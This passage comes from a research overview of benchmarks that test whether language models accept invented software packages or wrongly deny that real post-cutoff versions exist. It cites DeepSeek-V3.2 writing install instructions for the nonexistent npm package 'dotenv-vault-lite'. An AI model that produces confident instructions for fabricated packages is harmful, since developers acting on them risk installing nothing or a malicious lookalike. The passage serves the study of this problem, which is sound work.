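DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, wrote an installation command, settings and a security tip for `dotenv-vault-lite`, an npm package that doesn't exist. Of the other 16 models, 15 also accepted it. But the models accepted a misspelled real package only 14% of the time. These rates are far higher than the roughly 4% to 5% that Churilov measured, because Churilov's models chose the package names themselves, while in the tests by Dasu and colleagues the user supplied an invented one. The two studies also used different models, and Dasu and colleagues didn't test any closed ones.

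The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 possible requests, but the real packages in those requests weren't chosen to be newer than the models' training data. A model that rejected every unfamiliar name could therefore do very well on this benchmark and still deny the existence of every new release. Fabricated versions are one of the benchmark's 24 categories, but each category has only 6 to 20 prompts, which is too few to conclude much about versions alone.

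Other tests cover different parts of the problem. *HalluHard* (2026) counts a nonexistent version in an installation command as an error, but it isn't about new releases, and its research questions use articles from 2023 or earlier so that models will have seen them. Wang and colleagues checked versions against a registry, but the models chose those versions themselves. Kirichenko and colleagues included false premises and outdated information in their test of abstention. *LLMLagBench* uses questions about dated news, and Google DeepMind's 800-prompt test measures doubt about the year.

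None of these tests includes both real version names from after the cutoff and equally plausible invented ones, and none varies both the date and access to search. Developers can therefore find published figures for how often models accept invented packages, but not for how often the same models deny that real new versions exist.
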